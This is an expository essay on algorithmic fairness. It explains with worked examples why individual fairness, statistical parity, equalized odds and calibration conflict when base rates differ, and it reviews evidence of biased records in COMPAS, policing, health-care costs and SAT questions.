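### What group skew overlooks

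Even when skew is zero, an auditor cannot tell from it who within a group was accepted. The formula for skew uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares arrangements of people and ignores their identities. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives the general result that the distance is zero between any two arrangements that match after a relabelling that preserves distances and the share of people at each point. Scrambling people within a group therefore does not change the measured skew.

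Suppose WAE is true, and each of our groups has 600 qualified people. A college accepts the 600 qualified people from group A, but accepts all 400 unqualified people and only 200 of the qualified ones from group B. Group B's decisions are split 600 to 400, just like its qualifications, so the formula gives the college the same skew as if it had accepted the 600 qualified people from B.

The formula also doesn't detect when a decision reverses the groups' positions. Suppose 600 people in A and 400 in B are truly qualified, but a college accepts 400 from A and 600 from B. The groups are 0.20 apart in both spaces, so the between-group distortion is zero.

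A distortion that changes the distances within groups affects the skew and can lower it. In the earlier grit survey example, the skew was 3 because the survey put group B 3 points behind and widened the distance between the two halves of each group by 1 point. Suppose the survey instead widened that distance by 4 points. Group B would still be 3 points behind, but the skew would fall to 3/4. Judged by its skew, the survey would look less biased, even though it would be less accurate about individuals and no fairer to group B.

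Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object to the approach because it depends on a construct space that nobody can observe, and because decision-makers may care about something specific, such as loan default, rather than an abstract quality such as creditworthiness. They are right that nobody can calculate the skew between the construct and decision spaces for a real college, so Theorem 4.3 can only be conditional. But they go too far when they say that the existence of group skew just means that groups are different. Skew measures a change in distance, so two groups that differ by the same amount in both spaces have no skew between them.

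### When individual fairness produces parity

Dwork and colleagues had proved a more precise result about the relation between individual fairness and parity. If a rule is individually fair, meaning that it satisfies their Lipschitz condition, its parity gap is at most the earthmover (or Wasserstein) distance between the groups. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair rule has a gap of exactly that size.

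The upper limit comes from pairing each person in group B with a person in group A. If the records in the example are accurate, both people can have the same qualification in 800 of the pairs. The other 200 pairs each contain an unqualified person from B and a qualified person from A, at distance 1, so the average distance is the 0.20 calculated earlier. An individually fair rule cannot give the two members of a pair chances that differ by more than the distance between them, so the groups' average chances cannot differ by more than 0.20.

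Accepting exactly the qualified people produces this gap, so the limit cannot be lower in this case. For the general case, Dwork and coauthors use linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. Finding the most unequal rule that is still individually fair and finding the matching with the smallest average distance are two forms of the same problem, with the same answer.

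Therefore, all individually fair rules satisfy parity up to ε exactly when the earthmover distance between the groups is at most ε, again assuming that no two people are more than 1 apart. If the distance is larger, some individually fair rules violate parity up to ε, but others can still satisfy it. For example, a lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies both requirements however far apart the groups are.

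In the example, though, a lottery of that sort is the only way to satisfy both exactly. Individual fairness requires the same chance p for every qualified person and the same chance q for every unqualified person. The parity gap is then

(0.6p + 0.4q) − (0.4p + 0.6q) = 0.2(p − q)

which is zero only if p = q, so qualifications make no difference.

Friedler and colleagues describe the case in which the distance between the groups is small as unusual, because it requires something like WYSIWYG (we know the true distances between people) and something like WAE (the groups are close by those distances).

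### What parity costs when the groups are far apart

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, consider only the most accurate rule that achieves parity, since nobody wants to admit students by pure lottery. They adjust finished predictions to make the groups' distributions match while keeping the squared error as small as possible.

They illustrate this with predicted college grades. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the best adjustment takes the man and the woman at the same percentile of their own groups and gives both the average of their predictions. Suppose that at every percentile the woman's predicted grade is 0.4 higher than the man's. The adjustment raises every man's prediction by 0.2 and lowers every woman's by 0.2, so a man and a woman who were both predicted to get 3.0 now have predictions of 3.2 and 2.8.

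These two people were at distance zero, so any Lipschitz condition, whatever its constant, would require their predictions to stay equal. Xu and Strohmer prove that the most accurate parity rule always violates the condition in this way unless the original predictions already satisfy parity. Their theorem covers predictions with continuous distributions and assumes the rule can adjust any possible prediction in either group.

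The (ε, ε′) form of fairness, which Friedler and coauthors use, is less strict because it allows people at distance zero to get slightly different decisions. A college that tolerates a difference of 0.5 between very similar students could make the full adjustment in this example. One that tolerates only 0.3 could make half of it, which would leave the man and the woman 0.2 apart and halve the gap between the groups.

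According to Xu and Strohmer, this kind of parity counts people as similar, and treats them alike, if they hold the same position within their own group, whereas individual fairness compares them with everybody. Which comparison is right depends on whether equal scores in different groups indicate equal ability, which their theorem doesn't address.

The kind of difference between groups matters as well as its size. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes Zhou's experiment with a method that pushes groups towards parity, run on Adult, a widely used census dataset. Individual fairness was more likely to suffer when a large Wasserstein distance came from a difference in the groups' averages than when it came from a difference in their spread.

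### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues did not conclude that a decision-maker should give up parity when groups are far apart. In their example, a minority makes up 10 percent of the population, and a lender shows people one of two loan advertisements according to something like their credit score. In a population of 1,000, 90 of the 100 minority members would have low scores, as would 90 of the other 900 people.

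If the lender shows everyone with a low score the worse offer, it treats people with similar scores alike. But a lender that wanted to avoid minority customers could replace the worse offer with a hostile message. The message would drive away 90 percent of the minority and only 10 percent of everyone else, and the rule would still satisfy individual fairness. A lender that has to satisfy both parity and individual fairness again ends up with something close to a lottery that ignores credit scores.

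Their solution, which they call fair affirmative action, requires parity and still requires similar treatment for similar members of the same group, but relaxes the comparison between members of different groups. It first assigns each minority member a set of counterparts in the majority, with a probability for each. The assignment must spread the minority evenly over the majority, give similar people similar counterparts, and keep the total distance as small as possible. The decision-maker then finds the best individually fair rule for the majority, taking into account its effect on the minority members assigned to each person. Finally, each minority member gets the average treatment of their counterparts.

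We can apply this to the two groups of 1,000, treating group B as the minority and assuming the records are accurate. The 400 qualified people in B get qualified counterparts in A. Group A has 600 qualified people, which leaves 200 to be matched with the 600 unqualified people in B. Each unqualified person in B therefore has a 1/3 chance of getting a qualified counterpart and otherwise gets an unqualified one. If the college accepts exactly the qualified people in A, it also accepts every qualified person in B and gives each unqualified person in B a 1/3 chance. It accepts 600 people from A and, on average, 600 from B.

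Unlike Theorem 4.3, this method prevents the college from satisfying parity by picking the weakest members of B, because the assignment keeps people as close as possible to their counterparts. But an unqualified person in B has a one-in-three chance of a place, while an equally unqualified person in A has none. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average violation across groups is no larger than the average distance between minority members and their counterparts, which is 0.20 here.

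They give two reasons why a decision-maker might accept such violations. Comparisons between groups may be less reliable than comparisons within them, and the measured distances may miss potential that people had no chance to develop. To address the second, they suggest that a decision-maker could instead adjust the distances between groups until the groups are close together, so that the strongest members of one count as similar to the strongest members of the other. Individual fairness under the new distances would then produce parity. In Friedler and coauthors' terms, this adjustment builds WAE into the measure of similarity.

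### One mechanism cannot be right under both assumptions

The 2016 paper is known for claiming that each mechanism fails under the other worldview, but no numbered theorem supports this claim. Friedler and colleagues argue for it by imagining two groups that really differ in the construct and whose records exaggerate the difference. A group fairness mechanism gives both groups the same decisions overall, so members of the more able group get worse decisions than less able members of the other group. An individual fairness mechanism preserves the exaggerated gap, so the more able group gets better decisions than its ability warrants.

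The examples are persuasive, but they describe a world in which WAE and WYSIWYG are both false. The two groups of 1,000 cover the cases in which only one of them is true. Under WAE, as shown earlier, following the records creates a gap between groups that do not differ. Under WYSIWYG, parity is unfair by the paper's definition, because a college that accepts 500 people from each group turns away 100 qualified people in A while accepting every equally qualified person in B.

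The general proof is short. A mechanism sees only the records, so it makes the same decisions whichever assumption is true. If it changes no distance by more than b, and the groups' records are a distance W apart, then their decisions must be at least W − b apart. A group fairness mechanism allows them to be at most ε′ apart. One mechanism can meet both requirements only if

W ≤ b + ε′

In the example W is 0.20, so no mechanism with small tolerances can meet both.

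The impossibility result is that when the groups' records are far apart, no single mechanism can both preserve the differences in the records, as WYSIWYG requires, and give the groups equal decisions, as WAE requires. There is no conflict when the records are close together. This result is separate from the better-known conflict among statistical criteria such as equalized odds and predictive parity, which arises when groups have different base rates.

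Friedler and colleagues claim more broadly that no mechanism can guarantee individual fairness if there is measurement bias. This is true if the decision-maker doesn't know what the bias is. But someone who knew that a survey scored every member of group B three points too low could add the points back and treat similar people similarly. Friedler and colleagues mention work by Joseph and colleagues that tries to learn a separate correction for each group.

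The proof also doesn't show that individual and group fairness are inherently opposed. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the important difference is between the worldviews, and that either worldview can be expressed through individual or group fairness. Someone who thinks it is harder for one group to get a given score can build that belief into the distances between individuals, much as Dwork and coauthors suggested. Someone who trusts the records can use a group measure that allows selection rates to differ when base rates do.

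## Why parity conflicts with equal error rates and predictive parity

Someone who trusts the records can also check whether the decision-maker makes mistakes equally often in each group (equal error rates), or whether a "yes" is equally reliable in each (predictive parity). When base rates differ, both standards conflict with statistical parity and with each other.

These conflicts follow from arithmetic on decisions, recorded outcomes and group membership, so anyone with that data can check them. They do not involve a construct space, unlike Friedler and coauthors' result about mechanisms. The two are easy to confuse because writers call both an impossibility. According to Ferrara, the conflict between equal error rates and calibration is now called the "Impossibility Theorem of Fairness".

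### Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds as an alternative to parity. A decision rule satisfies equalized odds if it accepts qualified people at the same rate in every group (the true positive rate) and unqualified people at the same rate in every group (the false positive rate). A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

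Hardt and coauthors objected that parity rules out perfect prediction whenever the outcome is correlated with the group. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would still have to reject some of them or lend to some people who would default. Equalized odds always allows perfect prediction, because a perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero in every group. They also hoped equalized odds would give banks a reason to collect better data, since a bank would bear more of the cost of predicting badly for one group.

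Predictive parity compares people who received the same decision, rather than people with the same outcome. It requires that the share of selected people who are qualified be the same in each group. Sufficiency, its general form, extends this requirement to every possible decision or score, so the share of rejected people who are qualified must also be the same in each group.

For scores, the usual form of sufficiency is calibration. A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70 percent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity once somebody sets a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5, and everyone above it in one group scores 0.9 while everyone above it in the other scores 0.6. If the scores are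 calibrated, 90 percent of the people selected from the first group will have the outcome, compared with 60 percent of those selected from the second.

### The two groups of 1,000

Suppose the records in the running example are true, so that 600 people in group A and 400 in group B are qualified, and the decision-maker always picks qualified people first. Each cell gives the figure for A and then for B:

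| Selected from A and B | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selected people who are qualified | Rejected people who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| 600 and 600 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 33% | 100%, 67% | 0%, 0% |
| 500 and 500 | 83%, 100% | 0%, 17% | 100%, 80% | 20%, 0% |
| 400 and 400 | 67%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 33%, 0% |

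Selecting exactly the qualified people satisfies equalized odds and sufficiency but leaves a parity gap of 0.20. Selecting 600 people from each group closes the gap, but then a third of the unqualified people in B are selected, compared with none in A. A third of the people selected from B are also unqualified.

Parity conflicts with the full criteria, equalized odds and sufficiency, but the table shows that it can hold together with part of each. When 600 people are selected from each group, the true positive rates are still equal, so parity and equal opportunity both hold. When 400 are selected from each, everyone selected is qualified, so parity and predictive parity both hold.

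### Parity and equalized odds

The conflict with equalized odds follows from the identity that expresses a group's selection rate as its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remaining share times its false positive rate. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

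parity gap = (TPR − FPR) × (base rate of A − base rate of B)

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, a qualified person is no more likely to be selected than an unqualified one, so the predictor is useless. Suppose a rule selects 90 percent of qualified people and 10 percent of unqualified people in both groups. It selects 58 percent of A and 42 percent of B. The gap of 0.16 is the difference between TPR and FPR (0.8) times the difference in base rates (0.2).

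Allowing a small parity gap helps only a little. If the decision-maker tolerates a gap of 0.05 but requires equalized odds, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 0.25 in our example. A rule that selected 60 percent of qualified people and 35 percent of unqualified people would just meet both conditions, but few employers would pay for it.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (January 2026) derives the same condition and illustrates it with a bank that preselects mortgage applications. In its invented data, a third of the 6,000 experienced workers and a tenth of the 2,000 young workers repay on time. If the bank selects 70 percent of those in each group who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not, it selects about 43 percent of all experienced workers and 34 percent of all young workers. The bank can instead select 30 percent of each group and keep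 the true positive rates at 70 percent, but the false positive rates are then 10 percent for experienced workers and about 26 percent for young workers.

The paper also explains the conflict with a graph. If we plot the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, all the combinations that give a group a certain selection rate lie on a straight line. The line's slope depends on the group's base rate, so two groups with different base rates have different lines. These lines cross at a single point, where the true and false positive rates both equal the selection rate. A lottery that ignored qualifications would produce that point.

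Equal selection rates can hide unequal error rates, and selection rates may differ even when error rates are equal. The paper therefore recommends examining base rates before relying on parity. This is sensible advice, but an auditor without outcome data will often have to estimate base rates from the same sort of records that made parity attractive.

The conflict also depends on the outcome having only two values. Suppose applicants are weak, average or strong, and a college admits none of the weak, half of the average and all of the strong, whatever their group. If one group is 20 percent weak, 60 percent average and 20 percent strong, and the other is 40 percent weak, 20 percent average and 40 percent strong, the college admits half of each group. This useful rule satisfies both parity and equalized odds even though the groups differ, but only because the differences happen to cancel out.

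### Parity and sufficiency

The argument for sufficiency is just as short. Call the selection rate s, the share of selected people who are qualified u, and the share of rejected people who are qualified v. Every qualified person is either selected or rejected, so

base rate = s × u + (1 − s) × v

Under parity, both groups have the same s, and under sufficiency, they have the same u and the same v. The right-hand side is then the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal.

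A useless predictor violates predictive parity here. If the decision-maker chooses half of each group by lottery, 60 percent of those selected from A are qualified, but only 40 percent of those selected from B. Perfect prediction avoids this problem but violates statistical parity.

When base rates differ, calibrated scores cannot satisfy even a weak form of parity, in which the groups have the same average score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) note in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that under calibration, each group's average score equals its base rate. In our example, the averages would be 0.60 and 0.40, so the groups' score distributions must also differ.

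### The dispute over COMPAS

The third conflict, between equalized odds and sufficiency, emerged from an argument about COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

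Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that different base rates made some such imbalance unavoidable. If PPV is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend, then in any group

FPR = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that in both groups 60 percent of high-risk ratings are right and the tool identifies 65 percent of those who reoffend. The false positive rates must then be about 45 percent for Black defendants and 28 percent for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that equalizing these rates while keeping high-risk ratings equally reliable would mean missing about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffend. Letting reliability differ slightly between groups would leave many more options.

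Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, and suppose both averages are the same in each group. If the score is calibrated, then in each group

(1 − base rate) × x + base rate × y = base rate

Two groups with different base rates give two different equations, and the only solution to both is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Satisfying the criteria approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

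Parity played little part in this dispute. Chouldechova thought it suited hiring and admissions but found it hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

### Longer checklists and group-blind features

Smola and Smola proved in 2026 that no finite list of criteria, however long, can certify fairness in their sense, even if the criteria are loose enough to be compatible with each other and base rates are equal. In the basic version of their theorem, each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every criterion on the list fails some other criterion.

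Suppose the list of criteria contains only equal average scores. Half of one group scores 40 and half scores 60, while half of the other scores 30 and half scores 70. Both averages are 50, so the model passes, but a cutoff at 65 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second. The auditor can add that cutoff to the list, but the list will still miss other differences. A list of m criteria imposes m equations on the shares of people at each possible value, and the requirement that the shares sum to one adds another. If there are at least m + 2 values, people can be moved between them without changing the result of any criterion.

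The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed audit as proof of fairness. But for Smola and Smola, certifying fairness means establishing that the two groups' data have the same distribution. Someone who accepts WYSIWYG may think that the groups really differ and that a fair model should reflect this. Smola and Smola themselves say that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. The theorem also doesn't apply when the data take only a few values. If the only information about applicants is whether they are qualified, comparing the two base rates shows whether the groups' data match.

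Smola and Smola distinguish the problem that these checklists are insufficient from the problem that the criteria are incompatible, and then connect the two. Infinite lists can certify parity, equalized odds or sufficiency for scores. But when base rates differ, a score that meets any two of these three criteria must be useless or perfect, if such a score exists at all.

They apply the same reasoning to methods that remove group information from applicants' features before anyone trains a model. If the transformed features satisfy both parity and equalized odds, and base rates differ, they carry no information about the outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, the trade-off between fairness and predictive signal is

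|TPR − FPR| ≤ (parity gap + error gap) / base-rate gap

where the error gap is the larger of the differences between the groups' true positive rates and their false positive rates. The bound holds in each group.

In our example the base-rate gap is 0.20. If the decision-maker follows the records, the parity gap is 0.20 and the error gap is zero, so the bound is 1, and perfect prediction reaches it. Selecting 500 from each group removes the parity gap but creates an error gap of about 0.17. The bound falls to 0.83, which equals the difference between the true and false positive rates in both groups. Both policies therefore have about as little combined unfairness as their accuracy allows.

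Smola and Smola compared three existing methods of learning fair features with this bound, using census data on income and the COMPAS data. Most results fell well below it, so these methods gave up more signal than the bound required. A simpler procedure, which sets separate, partly random cutoffs for each group, reached the bound until keeping error rates equal prevented further gain.

This result rules out useful transformed features only if a decision-maker demands both parity and equalized odds. One who wants parity alone can still have useful predictions, as the policy of selecting 500 from each group shows.

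### If the groups are equal in the construct

These conflicts arise only when base rates differ. If WAE is true of the quality the decision should track, the true base rates are equal or nearly equal. Parity, equalized odds and sufficiency can then all hold when we compute them using the true values of that quality.

Suppose each group has 600 qualified people, but the records wrongly list 200 of those in B as unqualified. A decision-maker who could identify the qualified people would select 600 from each group. In both groups, the true positive rate would be 100 percent, the false positive rate would be zero and everyone selected would be qualified. But an auditor who relied on the records would find a false positive rate of 33 percent in B and conclude that a third of the people selected from B were unqualified. These figures match those in the table above, where the records were accurate,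 so the auditor cannot use them to tell the two situations apart.

The reverse mistake is also possible. If a decision-maker follows the biased records and selects 600 people from A and 400 from B, the true positive rate in B is only 67 percent, because 200 of its 600 qualified people are turned away. Judged against those records, however, the selections appear to satisfy equalized odds and sufficiency perfectly.

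The criteria are compatible when base rates are equal, but a useful predictor may still fail to satisfy them. Kleinberg and colleagues' general example for equal base rates gives everyone the same score, which satisfies every criterion but provides no basis for choosing between people. If an exam measures one group more accurately than the other, a common cutoff can still produce unequal error rates. A college that adopts WAE only as a policy, while knowing that its records are accurate, still faces the conflict and has to accept unequal error rates to achieve parity.

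Chouldechova raised the problem of biased records in the COMPAS case. The data recorded whether the authorities had caught someone reoffending, and American police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. Some people counted as false positives may therefore have reoffended without being caught, and if detection rates differ between groups, comparisons of error rates will be misleading.

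Resampling the data can make recorded base rates equal, but it doesn't make WAE true. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a test of this approach by Sariola and colleagues on hiring data. After resampling, the usual measures suggested parity, but there was still a disparity of about 10 percent in data from an audit study, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

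## The view that groups are equal and the records are biased

Adjusting the data cannot make WAE true, so anyone who holds it as a belief about the world needs an argument for it. The usual argument is that there is no good reason to expect the groups to differ in the quality the decision should be based on, and that there are good reasons to distrust the records. If both premises hold, a gap in the records probably comes from how people measured the groups.

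### Why a gap may point to the measurement

A recorded gap between two groups has two parts:

recorded gap = true gap + gap added by measurement

Records show only the sum of the true gap and the measurement error, so how to divide a recorded gap between them depends on how large one expected each to be. Suppose someone thinks, before looking at any records, that the true gap between groups A and B is probably within 0.02 of zero, but that measurement error could easily add or remove 0.10. If we treat these figures as the standard deviations of two independent normal distributions centred on zero, a recorded gap of 0.20 should lead this person to estimate a true gap of about 0.008. Someone who expected true gaps to be as large as measurement errors should estimate half the recorded gap, 0.10.

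These two people have the same records and both reason correctly. They disagree about the first premise, which studies of measurement bias can't settle because they only address the second. Supporters of WAE therefore need a separate reason to expect small true gaps. One is that history and culture often define the groups, as Friedler and colleagues note. If people drew the line between two groups for reasons unrelated to talent, it would be odd for that line to separate the more talented from the less talented.

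The size of the measurement error matters too. If the records are right about A, for example, WAE is true only if they missed one in three of the qualified people in B. A study that finds some bias in the records supports WAE only if the bias is about as large as the gap.

### Who should have to prove what

A supporter of WAE can also argue that anyone who wants to turn away more members of one group because of a recorded difference should have to prove that the difference is real. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give the example of a model that predicts reoffending from arrests. If two groups reoffend equally often but police arrest one of them more, the model will tend to lead to longer sentences for that group, and hardly anyone would call that justified.

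This argument gives a decision-maker who doesn't know whether the groups are equal a reason to act as if they were, but no reason to believe that they are. Its strength depends on how harmful each mistake would be. An employer might hire some people who can't do the job by wrongly presuming equality, or reject people who can by wrongly trusting the records. The presumption no longer applies once there is good evidence about the quality itself.

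### Speeding tickets and arrests

Driving speed is one of the few constructs that researchers can observe directly. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) covers 222,838 Florida drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing company. The researchers calculated each car's speed from location readings ten seconds apart and matched the drivers to records of speeding tickets. Among drivers travelling at the same speed, those from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a ticket, and they paid 23 to 34 percent more in fines. The researchers found no evidence that accidents or repeat offences explained the difference.

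The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), a university summary of the research, reports no discernible difference in how the groups drove. If police ticketed 100 of every 1,000 white drivers, they would ticket 124 to 133 of every 1,000 minority drivers who drove the same way. The study therefore supports both premises. An insurer who relied on tickets would infer a difference in driving that didn't exist. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute cautions that the findings may not hold for drivers outside Lyft or Florida.

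Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, accept that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for, but they found a different pattern for violent crime. They examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one Black or white victim and one Black or white offender. After adjusting for differences between states, they found that police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, and generally arrested white offenders at a higher rate for robbery and assault.

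The main reason was that arrest rates were lower in places where Black people made up a larger share of offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into the less serious crimes against Black victims, and that Black communities may cooperate less with police after a history of over-policing.

For robbery and assault, Black offenders make up a smaller share of arrests than of the incidents known to police, which is the opposite of what would support the argument for WAE. The study doesn't establish how often each group offends, because it leaves out unreported crimes. It does give good reason to distrust arrests as a measure of offending, but the direction of the error depends on the offence and the place, so knowing that arrest records are biased isn't enough to infer that the groups offend equally.

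### Health-care costs in place of need

The best-known study of biased records, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), found that the groups were unequal. It examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs, which its makers treated as a stand-in for medical need. The researchers compared its scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

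At the score that put patients into the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. This happened because the score was based on costs. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they had more trouble getting care and less trust in the health system.

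An auditor who checked the algorithm against recorded costs would have found little wrong, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues similarly that the algorithm would have passed conventional validity tests, because cost is easy to measure reliably even though it is a poor measure of need.

This is strong evidence against WYSIWYG, but also evidence against WAE. Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses, 58 percent more than the 1.20 of white patients. Their average costs were only 12 percent higher, at $8,442 against $7,540, so the cost records reflected only a small part of a real difference in health.

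Presuming the groups equal and requiring equal selection rates would have made matters worse for Black patients, whom the presumption was supposed to protect. They made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those whom the algorithm selected automatically, so their selection rate was already about 1.6 times that of white patients. Parity would have cut their share of those selected to 11.9 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer rule by replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the patients at the margin of selection were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5 percent.

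The better remedy was to predict something closer to need. The researchers trained new models on the same data. Among patients with the top 3 percent of scores, Black patients made up 14.1 percent when the model predicted costs and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. According to NIHCM, a health policy foundation, adding a prediction of chronic illness to the original algorithm reduced the racial bias by 84 percent.

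### The dispute over SAT questions

Friedler and colleagues' own example of measurement bias, the verbal part of the SAT, is more contested. The researchers they cite looked for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people from different groups have the same total score but different chances of answering a particular question correctly. If, among test-takers with the same total, 60 percent of white people but only 50 percent of Black people get a question right, the question may be measuring something besides verbal ability.

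In 2003 Roy Freedle reported that, in such comparisons, easier verbal questions tended to favour white students and harder ones minority students. He attributed this to differences in cultural background. Santelices and Wilson repeated the analysis on newer tests in *Unfair Treatment?* (2010) and found the same pattern for Black students. Inside Higher Ed reported that they did not find it for Latino students.

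In *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, Dorans (2010) rejected Santelices and Wilson's conclusion. Dorans worked for the Educational Testing Service, which reviewed SAT questions for bias. Santelices and Wilson had relied on the correlation between a question's DIF and the share of people who answered it correctly. For one set of questions from 1999, this correlation was −0.41 in one of their samples and −0.14 in another. Dorans found a correlation of −0.18 in national data on about 257,000 people who took the same test. Black test-takers did worse than matched white test-takers by at most 9 percentage points on any question, and better by at most 6. On a second test, from 1994, the correlation was close to zero.

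A weak and unstable correlation is little evidence that the SAT is biased. But low differential item functioning (DIF) isn't good evidence that a test is fair, either. Analysts compare how members of different groups with equal total scores do on each question, so if every question understated Black students' ability to the same degree, the comparison would not detect the bias. DIF also cannot establish whether two groups have equal ability, because matching people on total score removes the difference between the groups' scores.

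Even Freedle did not think DIF accounted for the whole gap. He proposed an extra score for minority students that counted only the harder questions, and expected it to reduce the average gap by a third. Santelices and Wilson (2015), in *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits*, tested this score on Californian students. It was not significantly better than the ordinary score at predicting college results or improving minority students' chances of admission. They still thought Freedle's pattern was real, though less common than he had reported.

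Studies that compare SAT scores with later grades find that Black students earn lower college grades than their scores predict. We would expect the reverse if the test understated their ability. A supporter of WAE can reply that college grades are records too, and that Black students may have a harder time at college for reasons unrelated to ability. Some researchers attribute the pattern to differences in students' experience of college, but the question is not settled.

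### Repairing the data

A decision-maker who accepts WAE still has to decide which members of each group to select. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that changes applicants' scores before anyone uses them, so that both groups have the same distribution of scores and everyone keeps their rank within their own group.

The method first finds each person's rank in their group, such as the top fifth. It then looks up the score at that rank in every group and takes the median of those scores, which becomes the new score for everyone at that rank. In symbols, a person in group g with score y gets

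repaired score = Q(F_g(y))

where F_g(y) is the person's rank in group g, and Q(u) is the median of the groups' scores at rank u. With two groups, the midpoint serves as the median. Feldman and colleagues chose the median because it keeps the total earthmover distance between the original and repaired distributions as small as possible.

Suppose each group has five applicants and the pass mark is 60:

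| Rank in group | Score in A | Score in B | Repaired score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 | 76 | 64 | 70 |
| 3 | 64 | 52 | 58 |
| 4 | 50 | 44 | 47 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 35 |

Before the repair, three people in A and two in B pass, which gives the same selection rates as in the groups of 1,000, 0.60 and 0.40. After the repair, the two groups have equal selection rates at every pass mark. Two people pass in each group, or three if the decision-maker lowers the mark to 55.

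The repair gives different scores to two people who both scored 64. The one in A came third and drops to 58, while the one in B came second and rises to 70. This can be right if WAE is true, because when the groups have the same distribution of ability, the second-best person in B should be about as able as the second-best in A, who scored 76. In 2016, Friedler and colleagues described repairs of this kind as attempts to reconstruct the construct space.

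Besides WAE, the reconstruction requires the original scores to rank the members of each group correctly. If a test underrates only those members of B who went to poor schools, their ranks within B are wrong, and the repair preserves the mistake. The method also does not recover anyone's true level of ability, because WAE does not specify the groups' shared distribution.

Feldman and colleagues repair each score separately, which can still leave selection rates unequal when applicants have several scores. Suppose half of each group has high grades and half has high test scores. If everyone in group A with high grades also has high test scores, half of A has both. If grades and test scores are unrelated in group B, only a quarter of B has both. A college that requires both will then select from A at twice the rate it selects from B, even though each score on its own has the same distribution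 in the two groups.

Someone who doubts that the groups are exactly equal can make a partial repair, which moves each score only part of the way to its fully repaired value. A half repair would change the two scores of 64 to 61 and 67. Feldman and colleagues offer this option because a full repair may make predictions less accurate. They add that lower accuracy may be desirable if the earlier accuracy came from reproducing discriminatory decisions.

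They also compare their method to a Texas policy that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas, so students compete within their own school. Because school correlates with race, ranking students this way also reduces racial differences in admission.

### Unequal lives before the decision

The first premise is the weakest part of the case for WAE. Unequal schooling, health and wealth can produce real differences between groups before anyone makes a decision. A student whose school never taught algebra will probably know less algebra at eighteen, and a family with no savings may be more likely to miss a loan payment after losing a job.

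The mistreatment that makes people distrust the records can also make the groups unequal. In the health-care study, worse access to care lowered the recorded costs of Black patients and may well have made some of them sicker. Evidence of mistreatment makes both measurement bias and real differences more likely, so it does not by itself favour WAE.

Supporters can answer by choosing an earlier construct, such as potential at birth, which unequal schools cannot have affected. That is reasonable for a college that can teach what the schools did not. But potential at birth is of little use to a lender, who needs to know whether borrowers can repay now, or to a hospital hiring surgeons.

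Supporters of WAE can also claim equality only for particular qualities. Yeom and Tschantz mention physical strength as a case where requiring a model to select men and women equally often could make it useless. A supporter can accept this and still hold that the groups are equal in honesty or diligence. The supporter then needs evidence for each quality separately, such as the Florida study provided for driving speed.

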